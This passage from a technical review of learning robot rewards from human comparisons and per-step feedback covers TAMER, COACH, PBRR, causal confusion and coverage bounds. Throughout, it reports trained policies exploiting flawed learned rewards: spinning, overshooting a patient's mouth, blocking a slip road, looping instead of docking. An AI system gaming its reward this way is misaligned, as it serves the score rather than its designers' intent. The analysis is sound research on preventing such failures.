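The main comparison covers three simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer), segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps, and runs of various lengths. The three rival methods, Online DPO, P3O and ZPG, also use no reward model, but they compare whole trajectories. In the longest runs, at least one version of SP3O beat all of them on every robot. On Swimmer, SP3O's reward per step rose as runs became longer, while the reward of all three rivals fell. But on Ant, Online DPO also improved with longer runs.

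Assmus and colleagues showed the simulated judge the same number of steps for SP3O as for Online DPO and P3O, but short segments produce many more verdicts. With runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, SP3O has 50 times as many pairs. The judge gave 50 answers for each pair, for a total of over 11 million answers in 100 policy updates. It also judged the future by adding up the rewards from the rest of the recorded run, which a person watching the clip would not see. The results show that comparing segments can work better than comparing whole runs when verdicts take almost no effort to collect. Assmus and colleagues restrict the method to tasks where feedback is easy to obtain.

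### Assuming that every step of the better clip is better

Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, use a shortcut to divide the verdict. They fine-tune diffusion policies, which start from a random action and refine it by removing noise in stages. Their derivation begins with a person choosing between two actions in the same state. Since labelling single actions takes a lot of work, they extend it to whole trajectories by assuming that each step of the preferred trajectory is likely to be better than the corresponding step of the other. The loss for a pair is then a sum over steps,

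−Σₜ log σ(Δₜ),

where Δₜ measures how much more the policy now favours the preferred trajectory's action at step t over the other trajectory's action, compared with the original policy.

Suppose the cup robot lifts the cup carefully, pushes past a person and puts the cup down carefully, for a return of 2. In another run it lifts the cup carelessly, waits for a person and puts the cup down carelessly, for a return of 1. A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers the first run 73% of the time. Minimizing the loss on a preference for the first run correctly trains the robot to be careful when lifting the cup and putting it down, but it also trains the robot to push past people instead of waiting.

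A summed loss also rewards the push in its first update. But the pull towards pushing fades as the policy learns careful handling, because careful handling can account for the verdict. Suppose training has reached Δ = 2 for the lift, 2 for the put-down and −1 for the doorway, where the policy has become more inclined to wait. Under the summed loss, the total is 3 and the remaining pull towards pushing is 1 − σ(3), or about 0.05. Under the step-by-step loss, it is 1 − σ(−1), or about 0.73, because the doorway has its own term, which the other steps can't reduce.

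With many random pairs, the shortcut can still train the robot to wait rather than push. If the robot's care with the cup doesn't depend on how it treats people, a run with a push beats a run with a wait only about 30% of the time, so most verdicts favour waiting. That majority shrinks as runs get longer. With 50 handling steps, each careful half the time, the run with the push would win about 43% of the time. But if the robot were careful whenever it pushed and careless whenever it waited, the run with the push would win 73% of the time, and the robot would learn to push.

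The shortcut also assumes that corresponding steps are comparable. At step 20, one robot may be reaching the doorway while the other is already putting down its cup. Even if both are at the doorway, the doorway may be occupied in only one run. Vatsa and colleagues' derivation cancels a state-dependent term, which is exact only if both actions start from the same state.

RoDiF's final loss treats each step comparison as a vote and allows a chosen fraction of the votes to fail. This is meant to handle wrong labels, but it could also let the policy violate a wrong comparison about the doorway. However, the loss does not identify which comparisons are wrong, so the policy could equally violate a correct one.

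The method did well at changing how a robot carries out a task. In an obstacle course, the share of runs that followed the preferred route on the left rose from 20% to 88%, and it still reached 84% when the researchers reversed 30% of the labels. In a sorting task, the preferred order became only somewhat more common, rising from 23% to 38% with correct labels. All five tasks in the study involved preferences among several ways to do the job, and none tested a single harmful action in an otherwise preferred run.

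### How long a clip should be

A one-step clip at the doorway would make clear which action the verdict concerns, but it might not show whether the person had to jump aside. A longer clip would show this, but the verdict would then cover more actions.

Assmus and colleagues analyse a related trade-off. Suppose a person watches N steps in total, cut into segments of L steps, and makes an error of at most ν when judging how well things will go after a segment ends. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

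(1/(1 − γ)) · √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) ν.

The first term grows with L because there are fewer segments when each one is longer. The second shrinks as L grows because the person's error about the future comes later and counts for less. If γ is 0.9, ν is 1 and δ is 0.05, the bound is lowest at 29 steps when N is 100,000 and at 41 steps when N is a million.

Assmus and colleagues found the same pattern in a HalfCheetah simulation with segments of 5 to 40 steps, where the best length increased with the number of steps the program could judge. A program made all the judgements, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long people need to watch. The bound concerns the policy's average value, not the score of any one action. An engineer who wants to teach the robot to wait at the doorway may need shorter clips than one who only wants to raise its average return.

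Matched pairs largely avoid this trade-off. The later steps of the two clips may differ by chance, but any average difference between them results from the chosen action. The person can therefore watch for as long as necessary without making it less clear which action the verdict is about.

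## Why a reward model that predicts preferences well can still train bad behaviour

Engineers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred clip the higher score. Those clips show behaviour the robot has already produced. Training then searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, which may be something the comparisons barely covered and the model scores wrongly.

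Suppose people care a little about speed, so waiting for someone in the doorway now scores 0.9 for the cup robot instead of 1. A reward model scores everything correctly except pushing, which it gives a 1, the same as going through an empty doorway. If the judge always prefers the run with the higher return, this model picks the wrong run in only about one random pair in 150,000, when one run has a push, the other has a wait, and the handling is equally careful in both. In about one pair in 800, the model predicts a tie where the judge has a preference, or the reverse. Both errors are rare enough that an ordinary test set would hardly reveal the fault.

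Under this model, however, pushing scores 0.1 points higher than waiting. Training produces a robot that handles every cup carefully but pushes past everybody, so pushes rise from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 100. Its regret is only 0.009 points per run, because the doorway is usually empty. The regret would be much larger if training also made the robot meet people more often. If it found a shortcut through a doorway that always had someone in it, it would push past a person in every run and lose 0.9 points each time compared with waiting there.

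### When low error keeps regret low

Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and Ĵ(π) its expected return under the reward model. Let π\* be the best policy and π̂ the policy with the highest predicted return. The regret of π̂ is then

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest predicted return. The regret is therefore at most the model's error on the best policy plus its error on the learned policy. A test set measures the model's error on the runs that people compared, not either of these errors.

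Coverage connects them. Let ε be the model's average error per run in the data, and suppose that no step is more than C times as common under either policy as it is in the data. Then

regret ≤ 2Cε.

The blind model is off by one point in 1 of every 1,000 runs, so ε is 0.001. Taking the shortcut makes pushes 1,000 times as common, so C is 1,000. The bound is therefore 2 points, while the actual loss is 0.9. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 with the same C, ε would have to be 20 times smaller.

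In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues prove that if every possible step has some chance of appearing in the data, a reward model with low enough error on those data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still train a policy with high regret. They also show that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy.

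Accuracy is a looser measure than ε because it ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to everything the starting policy tends to do. A less accurate model with bigger gaps between rewards can improve the policy faster. For example, a model that scored a careful lift 1.001 and a careless one 1 would rank them correctly, but training would only weakly favour the careful lift. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a constant spread. Rescaling would help if all the gaps were tiny, but not if one important gap were tiny compared with the others.

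*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. Models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

### Causal confusion in learned rewards

The blind model fails because pushes are rare. A reward model can also go wrong on common behaviour if a feature that people don't care about tends to accompany what they prefer. Researchers call this causal confusion.

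In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in three simulated tasks: moving a jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. They took policies trained on the true reward and mixed in varying amounts of random action, which produced 324 runs of very different quality. A program compared every pair of runs by their true reward, giving 52,326 comparisons. They then trained some policies on the reward learned from these comparisons and others on the true reward.

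| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one, so poor policy training does not explain these failures.

The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin. In the original runs, joint speed was weakly correlated with reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. That did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the trained policy could spin far faster than anything in the data and collect a large reward. In the feeding task, most runs approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction instead of reducing its distance from the mouth, so the robot earned more reward by carrying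 the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

With more comparisons of the same kind, success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set, but success at scratching never exceeded about 1%. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, was an exception. With the full set of comparisons, its learned reward rated the good policy above the bad one.

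Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds from the reward model greatly improved performance on Reacher. It did not fix the feeding task, because there the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was one the model needs. Leaving out a relevant input was worse. When the reward model had no information about where the food was, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the model had all the relevant inputs.

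Mistakes in the judgements made the policies worse without lowering test accuracy. Tien and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that depends on the states and actions it is averaged over. On the original feeding data, the reward learned from noisy judgements was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect judgements (0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away on the behaviour that training produced (0.164 against 0.130). An engineer who measured the distance only on the original data would therefore have chosen the reward that trained worse policies.

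### Collecting new comparisons during training

One remedy is to keep asking people about the policy's latest behaviour. The endless volleys in Pong occurred in runs where Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start. A program judged those comparisons using the true reward, so human error does not explain the volleys.

New comparisons would also reveal the fault in the cup robot's reward model. Once the robot pushes past everybody, 1,000 pairs of its latest runs include about 20 with a push, compared with 2 before. It now handles every cup carefully, so the two runs in each of those pairs differ only in the push. These pairs are enough to estimate the penalty for a push, relative to an empty doorway, with a standard error of about 0.5. The fault is much easier to find once the policy exploits it, but outside a simulator the robot would have to push past about 20 people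 first.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changed did not solve the problem for Tien and colleagues. They took 10 runs of the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original runs, updated the reward model and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. They call the experiment preliminary. It also updated the existing reward model each time instead of training a new one, which may have made an early mistake harder to correct. New comparisons also can't help if the reward model's inputs leave out something the preferences depend on, such as whether someone is in the doorway.

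### Pessimism and limits on departure

Engineers can instead restrict how the policy uses uncertain reward estimates. A pessimistic learner, which gives low values to actions that rarely appear in the comparisons, would at first avoid pushing. But if the reward model's inputs do not distinguish pushes from hundreds of harmless trips through the doorway, its estimate will look certain and pessimism will not lower the value of pushing.

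Another approach penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy π₀, often the one that produced the data. If the penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from π₀, and actions do not affect later states, the best policy is

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(r̂(s, a)/β),

where r̂ is the learned reward. Take the cup robot's present policy as the reference and train it on the blind model. With β = 1, it pushes past 11% of people, hardly more than before, but it also handles the cup carefully only 73% of the time. With β = 0.1 its handling is almost perfect and it pushes past 23%. With β = 0.02 it pushes past 94%. The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones, and no setting brings pushing below the 10% of the reference policy.

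Tien and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind. They trained a classifier to distinguish the original data from the new policy's behaviour, used it to estimate the divergence between them, and subtracted the estimate from the reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and performance became even worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit errors in the classifier too. They suspect that other ways of applying a penalty could still work.

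### Asking people for their reasons

A comparison records which clip is better but not why, so the reward model can learn the wrong reason for the preference, a problem called causal confusion. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger", in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*.

Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a fixed language model to turn the reason into a vector ψ, and a trainable network to turn each clip into a vector φ. It then splits φ into a part that lies along ψ and a remainder:

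φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Both φ∥ and φ⊥ contribute to the clip's reward, but training fits the Bradley-Terry model using only the contribution of φ∥, so the stated reason has to account for the preference. The stricter of two versions also pushes the two clips' φ⊥ contributions to be equal, which discourages the model from using anything else to explain the preference.

The main test used simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. On the picking task with camera images as input, a standard reward model's accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, far below chance, because it had learned to favour a colour. After the swap, a standard model trained on four tasks together reached 53%, and ReCouPLe reached 96%. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's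 rewards also succeeded more often than those trained on the alternatives. With numerical inputs instead of images, providing reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy from 54% to 78%.

Part of the improvement came from the mix of tasks. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, which weakened the link between size and colour. If it had been red in every task, nothing in the method would obviously have stopped the network from representing redness along the axis for "larger". A program also wrote all the reasons, so they were always relevant. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

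In the cup robot example, a person who gave the reason "it pushed past someone" would separate the push from the handling of the cup in one answer, which otherwise takes many. But they can only give that reason if they have seen a push.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

A hand-written reward may be right about most things but badly wrong about a few. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use comparisons to learn a correction g, which they add to the existing reward instead of learning a new one. Reward hacking means scoring highly on a flawed reward without doing what its designer wanted.

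Each round of their method, PBRR, trains a policy on the corrected reward and collects comparisons between its runs and those of a reference policy. It then fits g again from scratch by minimising

preference loss + λ₁ · average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ · average of g(preferred run)².

The preference loss is the standard Bradley-Terry loss, and g of a run is the sum of the corrections along it. The first average covers pairs that the original reward ranked correctly, and keeps the correction small on them. The second covers pairs that it ranked wrongly, and keeps the correction small on the preferred run, so most of the correction has to come from lowering the other run's score. This suits rewards that score bad behaviour too highly, which the researchers consider the most common cause of reward hacking.

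The tests of PBRR covered pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the traffic task, the original reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the trained cars maximised it by blocking the slip road so that nobody could join. PBRR matched or beat every alternative in final performance. After two rounds, it was clearly ahead in every task except traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch.

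One alternative was to train on the original reward with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. This did worse than PBRR, even though the researchers used the true reward to choose the best type and strength of penalty, which a real engineer could not do. Their reference policies were mediocre, so staying close to them ruled out good behaviour as well as bad. PBRR uses the reference policy only for comparison, and it matched or beat the alternatives even when that policy was random.

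The tomato task also shows how a reward learned from scratch can fail. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, and runs that visited more tomato squares always won their comparisons. After 1,800 comparisons, the standard method had learned to reward every step onto a tomato square, and the robot stayed at a single tomato.

Under strong assumptions, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once PBRR's policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people judge by regret without mistakes, that they compare all the runs the two policies can produce, and that the corrected reward fits every answer. In the experiments, a program judged runs by their return instead, with some noise. The number of comparisons would also be large for human judges, ranging from 361 per round in the grid world and traffic tasks to 6,241 in the pandemic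 task. The repair did not always last either, since performance eventually fell when the researchers trained for longer on the repaired insulin reward.

### What agreement with human rankings shows

An engineer who tunes a reward by hand can also check it against human comparisons. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the running score that one group saw in the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, measures this agreement as

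(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so it has the same weakness as accuracy. On random pairs, the reward that ignores pushing would score about 0.999.

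The study does suggest that agreement is useful. People who saw the score reported 30% less mental workload and wrote rewards that led to successful landings more often, although the two success rates had standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. But the score covered only 15 pairs. A reward that agreed with the expert on 82% of all pairs would match the expert on all 15 about one time in 20, and more often if somebody had tuned it on those pairs.

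Muslimani and colleagues then built Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that an algorithm can maximise directly. On the expert's full set of 148 comparisons, it led to successful landings 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual cross-entropy loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simulator's own reward gave 100%. They also prove that, in the limit where Soft-TAC equals the coefficient, the rewards that maximise it are exactly those that rank every pair in the data as the person did. They call these rewards human-aligned, but the definition covers only the pairs in the data. About one in seven sets of 1,000 random cup-robot pairs contains no push, and on such a set the blind reward would count as human-aligned.

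Soft-TAC is also designed to limit the effect of mistaken answers. If a clip loses although the model predicted it would win by 3 points, the gradient with respect to the predicted score difference has magnitude 0.95 under the cross-entropy loss, but only 0.01 under Soft-TAC with its sensitivity set to 1. The smaller gradient helps when the judge made a mistake. It could do harm when the verdict is surprising because the model scores something in the clip wrongly, such as one of the few pushes in the data.

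## How absolute feedback on single steps works

A person who sees the cup robot push past somebody can mark that step as bad. They don't need to watch a second clip, and the rating doesn't have to be divided among several steps because it applies to only one.

The 2,000 runs in 1,000 random pairs contain 6,000 steps. Someone who labelled all of them would see a person in the doorway about 20 times, with 18 waits and 2 pushes. If each label is a score with a typical error of 0.5 points, averaging the labels for each action estimates the gap in score between waiting and pushing with a standard error of 0.37. Almost all of this error comes from having only two pushes, so unlimited waits would reduce it only to 0.35.

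So each push provides more information when it is labelled, but pushes are still just as rare. To see 20 of them, the engineer needs either about 20,000 ordinary runs or to start the robot at an occupied doorway, as for a matched pair.

### TAMER: predicting the trainer's signal

People often give this feedback live, pressing one key for good and another for bad while the robot acts. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, presented a method called TAMER that learns to predict these signals. In its simplest form, the prediction for an action is w·x, where x is a list of features of the state and action and w is a list of weights. When the trainer gives a signal h, the program updates the weights by

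w ← w + α(h − w·x)x

where α is the step size. The robot then takes whichever action has the highest predicted signal. If the trainer gives no signal, the program changes nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Suppose the cup robot starts with all weights at 0, α is 0.2, and one feature is 1 when the robot pushes past a person and 0 otherwise. A signal of −1 for a push lowers the prediction for pushing to −0.2, and a second such signal would lower it to −0.36. The prediction for waiting is still 0, so the robot waits after the first signal.

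In TAMER, Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. The robot therefore needs only the signal for its next action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would add up future signals.

By the time a trainer reacts to a step, a fast robot may have taken several more. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over recent steps, in proportion to the chance that the trainer was reacting to each one. The update stays the same, except that x becomes the weighted average of those steps' features. In Mountain Car, one of Knox and Stone's tests, a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed a delay anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get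 37.5% each.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, where the pieces fall slowly enough for a person to judge each placement. After two practice sessions, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. The best of the other learning methods that Knox and Stone list cleared 5 lines per game by then, although some cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people outperformed a well-tuned standard algorithm for the first five runs, then performed about as well as it did. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to tasks with high-dimensional states.

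### COACH: adjusting the policy directly

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It doesn't predict the trainer's signal. Instead, each signal f changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

θ ← θ + αf ∇log π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction in which θ must move to make the action more likely, so praise raises the action's probability and a reprimand lowers it. MacGlashan and colleagues show that this rule raises the expected return until it reaches a local optimum, provided the signal equals the action's advantage under the current policy. The cup robot scores 0.9 on average at an occupied doorway, so waiting has an advantage of 0.1 and pushing −0.9.

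In practice, trainers usually press a key that signals 1 or −1. Suppose θ is the log-odds of pushing and α is 1. One reprimand for a push lowers the chance of pushing from 10% to 4.3%, while praise for one wait lowers it only to 9.1%. The trainer would have to praise 14 waits to match that one reprimand. Labels on the rare pushes change the robot's behaviour most because it already waits most of the time.

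To handle delay, COACH applies each signal to the action from d steps earlier, and also keeps a fading record e of the actions before it:

e ← λe + ∇log π(a|s), then θ ← θ + αfe.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set d to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. With λ at 0.95, an action's share of the credit halved about every half second. A separate button gave feedback with a value of 4 and used a λ of 0.9999, so the share took almost four minutes to halve. The trainer could use this button to reward a long sequence of actions, but not to show which step was good.

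One of the researchers trained the robot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned three of them and failed at the two that combined simpler behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) combines COACH with deep neural networks. Its signals were −1, 0 or 1, and the best delay was one step, or just over a second. The right delay depends on the task and the trainer, so the engineer has to set it again for each new system.

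### Ratings, sketches and descriptions

The closest relative of a step label is a rating of a short segment. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use ratings from 1 to 10 for segments of up to 50 steps. They fit a reward model r̂ by minimising the average of

(v − Σ r̂)²

where v is the rating and the sum runs over the steps of the segment. A rating is absolute, so it can show that both of two clips are bad. But it covers a whole segment, so the model has to divide it among the steps, just as it does with a comparison.

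The scale can also cause problems. The lowest rating is 1, so the model learns a positive total even for terrible clips, and a robot that can prolong its run can earn more by doing so. Metz and colleagues simulated ratings with a program that divided the range of returns into ten equal intervals. If one clip is disastrous, nearly all the others fall in the top one or two intervals, and the ratings hardly distinguish them.

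In reward sketching, a person watches a recording and draws a curve that rises when things are going well and falls when they are going badly, which gives a number for every moment. This is quick because one stroke covers many frames, but the instructions must define what the curve's height means. If it means progress, the curve for the cup robot will climb steadily as the cup nears the other room, and a push may barely change it, because pushing gets the cup there sooner. A robot rewarded with the sum of these heights can also do well by standing still just short of the finish. The change in height from one moment to the next is closer to a judgement of the action than the height itself.

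A person can also label a kind of behaviour instead of a single instance. Metz and colleagues call this descriptive feedback, a judgement about all state-action pairs of a certain sort. "Pushing past someone in a doorway is bad" covers every push, including those the robot has never made. In their experiments, a program simulated such statements by grouping similar state-action pairs and giving a typical member of each group the group's average reward. This would fail for the cup robot if the program grouped its pushes with walks through an empty doorway, because the group's average reward would be almost as high as that of the walks alone. A person who described pushes in words would avoid that mistake, but would first have to think of pushing.

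### How people give this feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge an action by itself or against what the learner usually does. The researchers recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. They told each person that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and showed examples. The dog then behaved that way for two runs. In the third run, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was not the shortest. People rated each move on a slider from −50 to 50.

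| How the dog behaved in the first two runs | Average feedback on the first move of the third run |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People tended to praise the move if it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. This partly agrees with the advantage reading, since the same action can be better or worse than the learner's usual behaviour. But people also punished a dog that kept taking the "alright" route, even though it was doing no worse than before and its advantage was 0. They may have been comparing the move partly with the dog's past behaviour and partly with the route they wanted.

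A person's standards may also drift during training. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers expect more as the agent improves, but they didn't test this. MacGlashan and colleagues report that earlier studies found trainers giving less feedback as training went on, which could mean higher standards or tiredness. If a trainer praises a clumsy lift in the first hour and criticises the same lift in the third, a program that averages all the labels will score it near zero. Giving recent labels more weight would help, but it would also make the robot quicker to forget older lessons that still hold.

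Most people give more praise than criticism. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) examined the records of 46 people who had trained Tetris or Mountain Car agents. Of these, 45 gave more positive feedback than negative and one gave equal amounts, even though eight of the 46 had Tetris agents that could not clear ten lines a game. In an earlier study by other researchers, 69.8% of signals were positive. However, people seem to adjust to the learner. In the paper's new experiment, every trainer gave more praise than criticism when the robot took into account only the next feedback signal, but most gave more criticism than praise when it gave full or nearly full weight to future signals.

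Reaction times are better understood. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, which is 6 to 24 steps for their TurtleBot. If the cup robot took steps at that rate, a reprimand for a push could easily be applied to its first steps after the doorway.

None of these studies directly measured how often people misjudge an action whose value appears only later. Mountain Car gives a little evidence, because the car must first drive away from its goal to build up speed. Trainers who praised only movement towards the goal would leave it stuck in the valley. The agents did well on average, and the four trainers with no computer science background did at least as well as the others, but all the trainers had practised and could see the whole task on the screen. Knox and Stone left open what to do when an action's results appear only after a delay. For example, a trainer might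 praise the cup robot for a firm grip without realising that it will make the cup hard to put down.

### Why a label needs a stated meaning

A robot is five steps from its charger and receives a reward of −1 per step. If it drives straight to the charger after its first step, its return is −5 when that step is towards the charger and −7 when it is away. An honest trainer could label these two steps in several ways.

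| What the label means | Step towards | Step away |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | −1 | −1 |
| Correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage, if the robot turns away half the time at this point | 1 | −1 |
| Advantage, if the robot always drives towards the charger | 0 | −2 |

A program that assumes the wrong meaning for its labels can learn the wrong behaviour even when every label is accurate. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses what several algorithms do with each of these three kinds of label.

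TAMER fails if the labels are immediate rewards, because it takes the action with the highest predicted label and both steps here have a label of −1. COACH can learn from immediate rewards, because its fading record gives earlier actions some credit for later rewards, but it ignores the discount factor γ. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, going left gives a reward of 4 at first and about 14 in total, while going right gives 10 at once. Going right is better if γ is below 0.6, but COACH would still learn to go left. Their variant, E-COACH, fixes this by multiplying the update at step t by γᵗ. They prove that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of label, although possibly only to a local optimum.

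The opposite mistake is to treat correctness labels as rewards and add them up. Shah and colleagues argue that this is safe, because a robot that always acts correctly collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and any wrong action removes a term. But the argument assumes that the run never ends. The robot one step from its charger gets a single point for docking. If it turns back instead, it gets 0 for that step and 1 for the next, and can repeat this forever, for a total of γ/(1 − γ²). That is more than 1 whenever γ is above about 0.62, so with a typical discount factor such as 0.9 the robot would never dock. Labelling wrong steps −1 instead of 0 would remove the profit from this loop, but a trainer who prefers praise to criticism may not do so consistently. (Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adds up future rewards, did learn from correctness labels in Shah and colleagues' simulated grid world, so the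 loop does not always appear in practice.)

Knox and Stone (2014) found such loops in feedback from real people. They took the reward models learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers and trained new agents to maximise the undiscounted sum of the predicted signals. All 19 agents ended up with the worst possible performance. The trainers had worked with agents that considered only the next signal, so they might have given different feedback to agents that looked further ahead. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 other people train a robot in a small maze, with a discount factor between 0 and 1. Success still fell as the discount factor rose.

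Performance recovered when Knox and Stone changed the maze so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start and the run continued. With any discount factor below 1, the robot then usually learned the task. With the same change, the charging robot would earn a point on every step by driving straight to the charger, but only on every other step by turning back. The change also makes Shah and colleagues' argument valid, because the run no longer ends. The fix was less reliable when the algorithm mostly updated its estimates for states near the robot, as many practical algorithms do.

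Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used the same kind of loop to find out what people mean by their feedback. In three sets of experiments, people trained virtual dogs and other simulated learners, some of which treated feedback as a reward to maximise. A teacher who expects the learner to maximise rewards should avoid creating loops that yield a net reward and remove any that appear. The researchers found that people were strongly biased towards using praise and punishment to signal what is correct. This is good evidence against treating live feedback as immediate reward. It doesn't settle whether people mean correctness or advantage. The dog study by MacGlashan and colleagues also shows that the same move can earn praise from one person and punishment from another.

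### Labels that go out of date

If labels are advantages, their values change as the robot improves, so a program that treats old labels as fixed scores can choose worse actions. Suppose the cup robot could also squeeze past the person slowly, which scores 0.5, compared with 0 for pushing and 1 for waiting. While the robot nearly always pushes, squeezing past has an advantage of about 0.5, and the trainer praises it. Once the robot nearly always waits, waiting has an advantage close to 0. TAMER's prediction for waiting then falls towards 0, while its prediction for squeezing past is still 0.5 from the earlier praise. The robot goes back to squeezing past people until the trainer corrects it.

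MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on the TurtleBot. They used TAMER to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, with many quick presses of the praise button, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they praised it with a single press, it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single press as a lower score for staying still, which brought that score below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

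Corrections of single actions have the same problem. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) considers feedback that tells a robot which way to change its action but not by how much. (One family of these methods is also called COACH but is unrelated to the algorithm above.) Older methods turn each correction into an exact target a short distance from the robot's action. If the cup robot walks at 1.0 metres per second and the trainer says "slower", the target might be 0.9. If the right speed is 0.5 and the robot eventually reaches it, training on the old correction again will pull the robot back towards 0.9. Engineers have often discarded all but the most recent feedback to avoid this.

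Li and colleagues' method, CLIC, instead treats each correction as a set of acceptable actions. If the trainer says "slower" when the robot walks at 1.0 metres per second, the set covers a range of lower speeds, including 0.5, so the correction stays valid as the robot improves. The set also contains many poor actions, such as walking at 0.1, so the trainer has to narrow it with later corrections, for instance by saying "faster" when the robot walks at 0.3. In simulations and on real robots, CLIC performed about as well as the best existing methods when the corrections were accurate, and much better when they were noisy or incomplete.

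## Trajectory comparisons and per-step feedback compared

When feedback rates a whole run instead of each step, the learner has to work out which steps were responsible for the rating. Trajectory comparisons therefore seem to need far more data than per-step labels, and in older theory the guarantees for whole-run feedback could worsen exponentially as runs got longer. Several papers since 2025 show when this exponential dependence is inherent to the problem and when it was only a weakness of the proofs.

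### Two measures of coverage

Suppose a robot makes ten choices in a row between left and right. There is one state per step, so earlier choices don't affect later ones. The robot collected its data by choosing at random, and an engineer wants to judge a policy that always goes left.

Trajectory coverage compares the chances of complete runs. If π is the new policy, μ is the policy that collected the data, and d(τ) is the chance that a policy produces trajectory τ, then

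C_traj = the largest value of d^π(τ) / d^μ(τ) over all trajectories τ.

The new policy is certain to go left ten times, and the old one did so once in 1,024 runs, so C_traj is 1,024. State-action coverage compares the chances of single steps:

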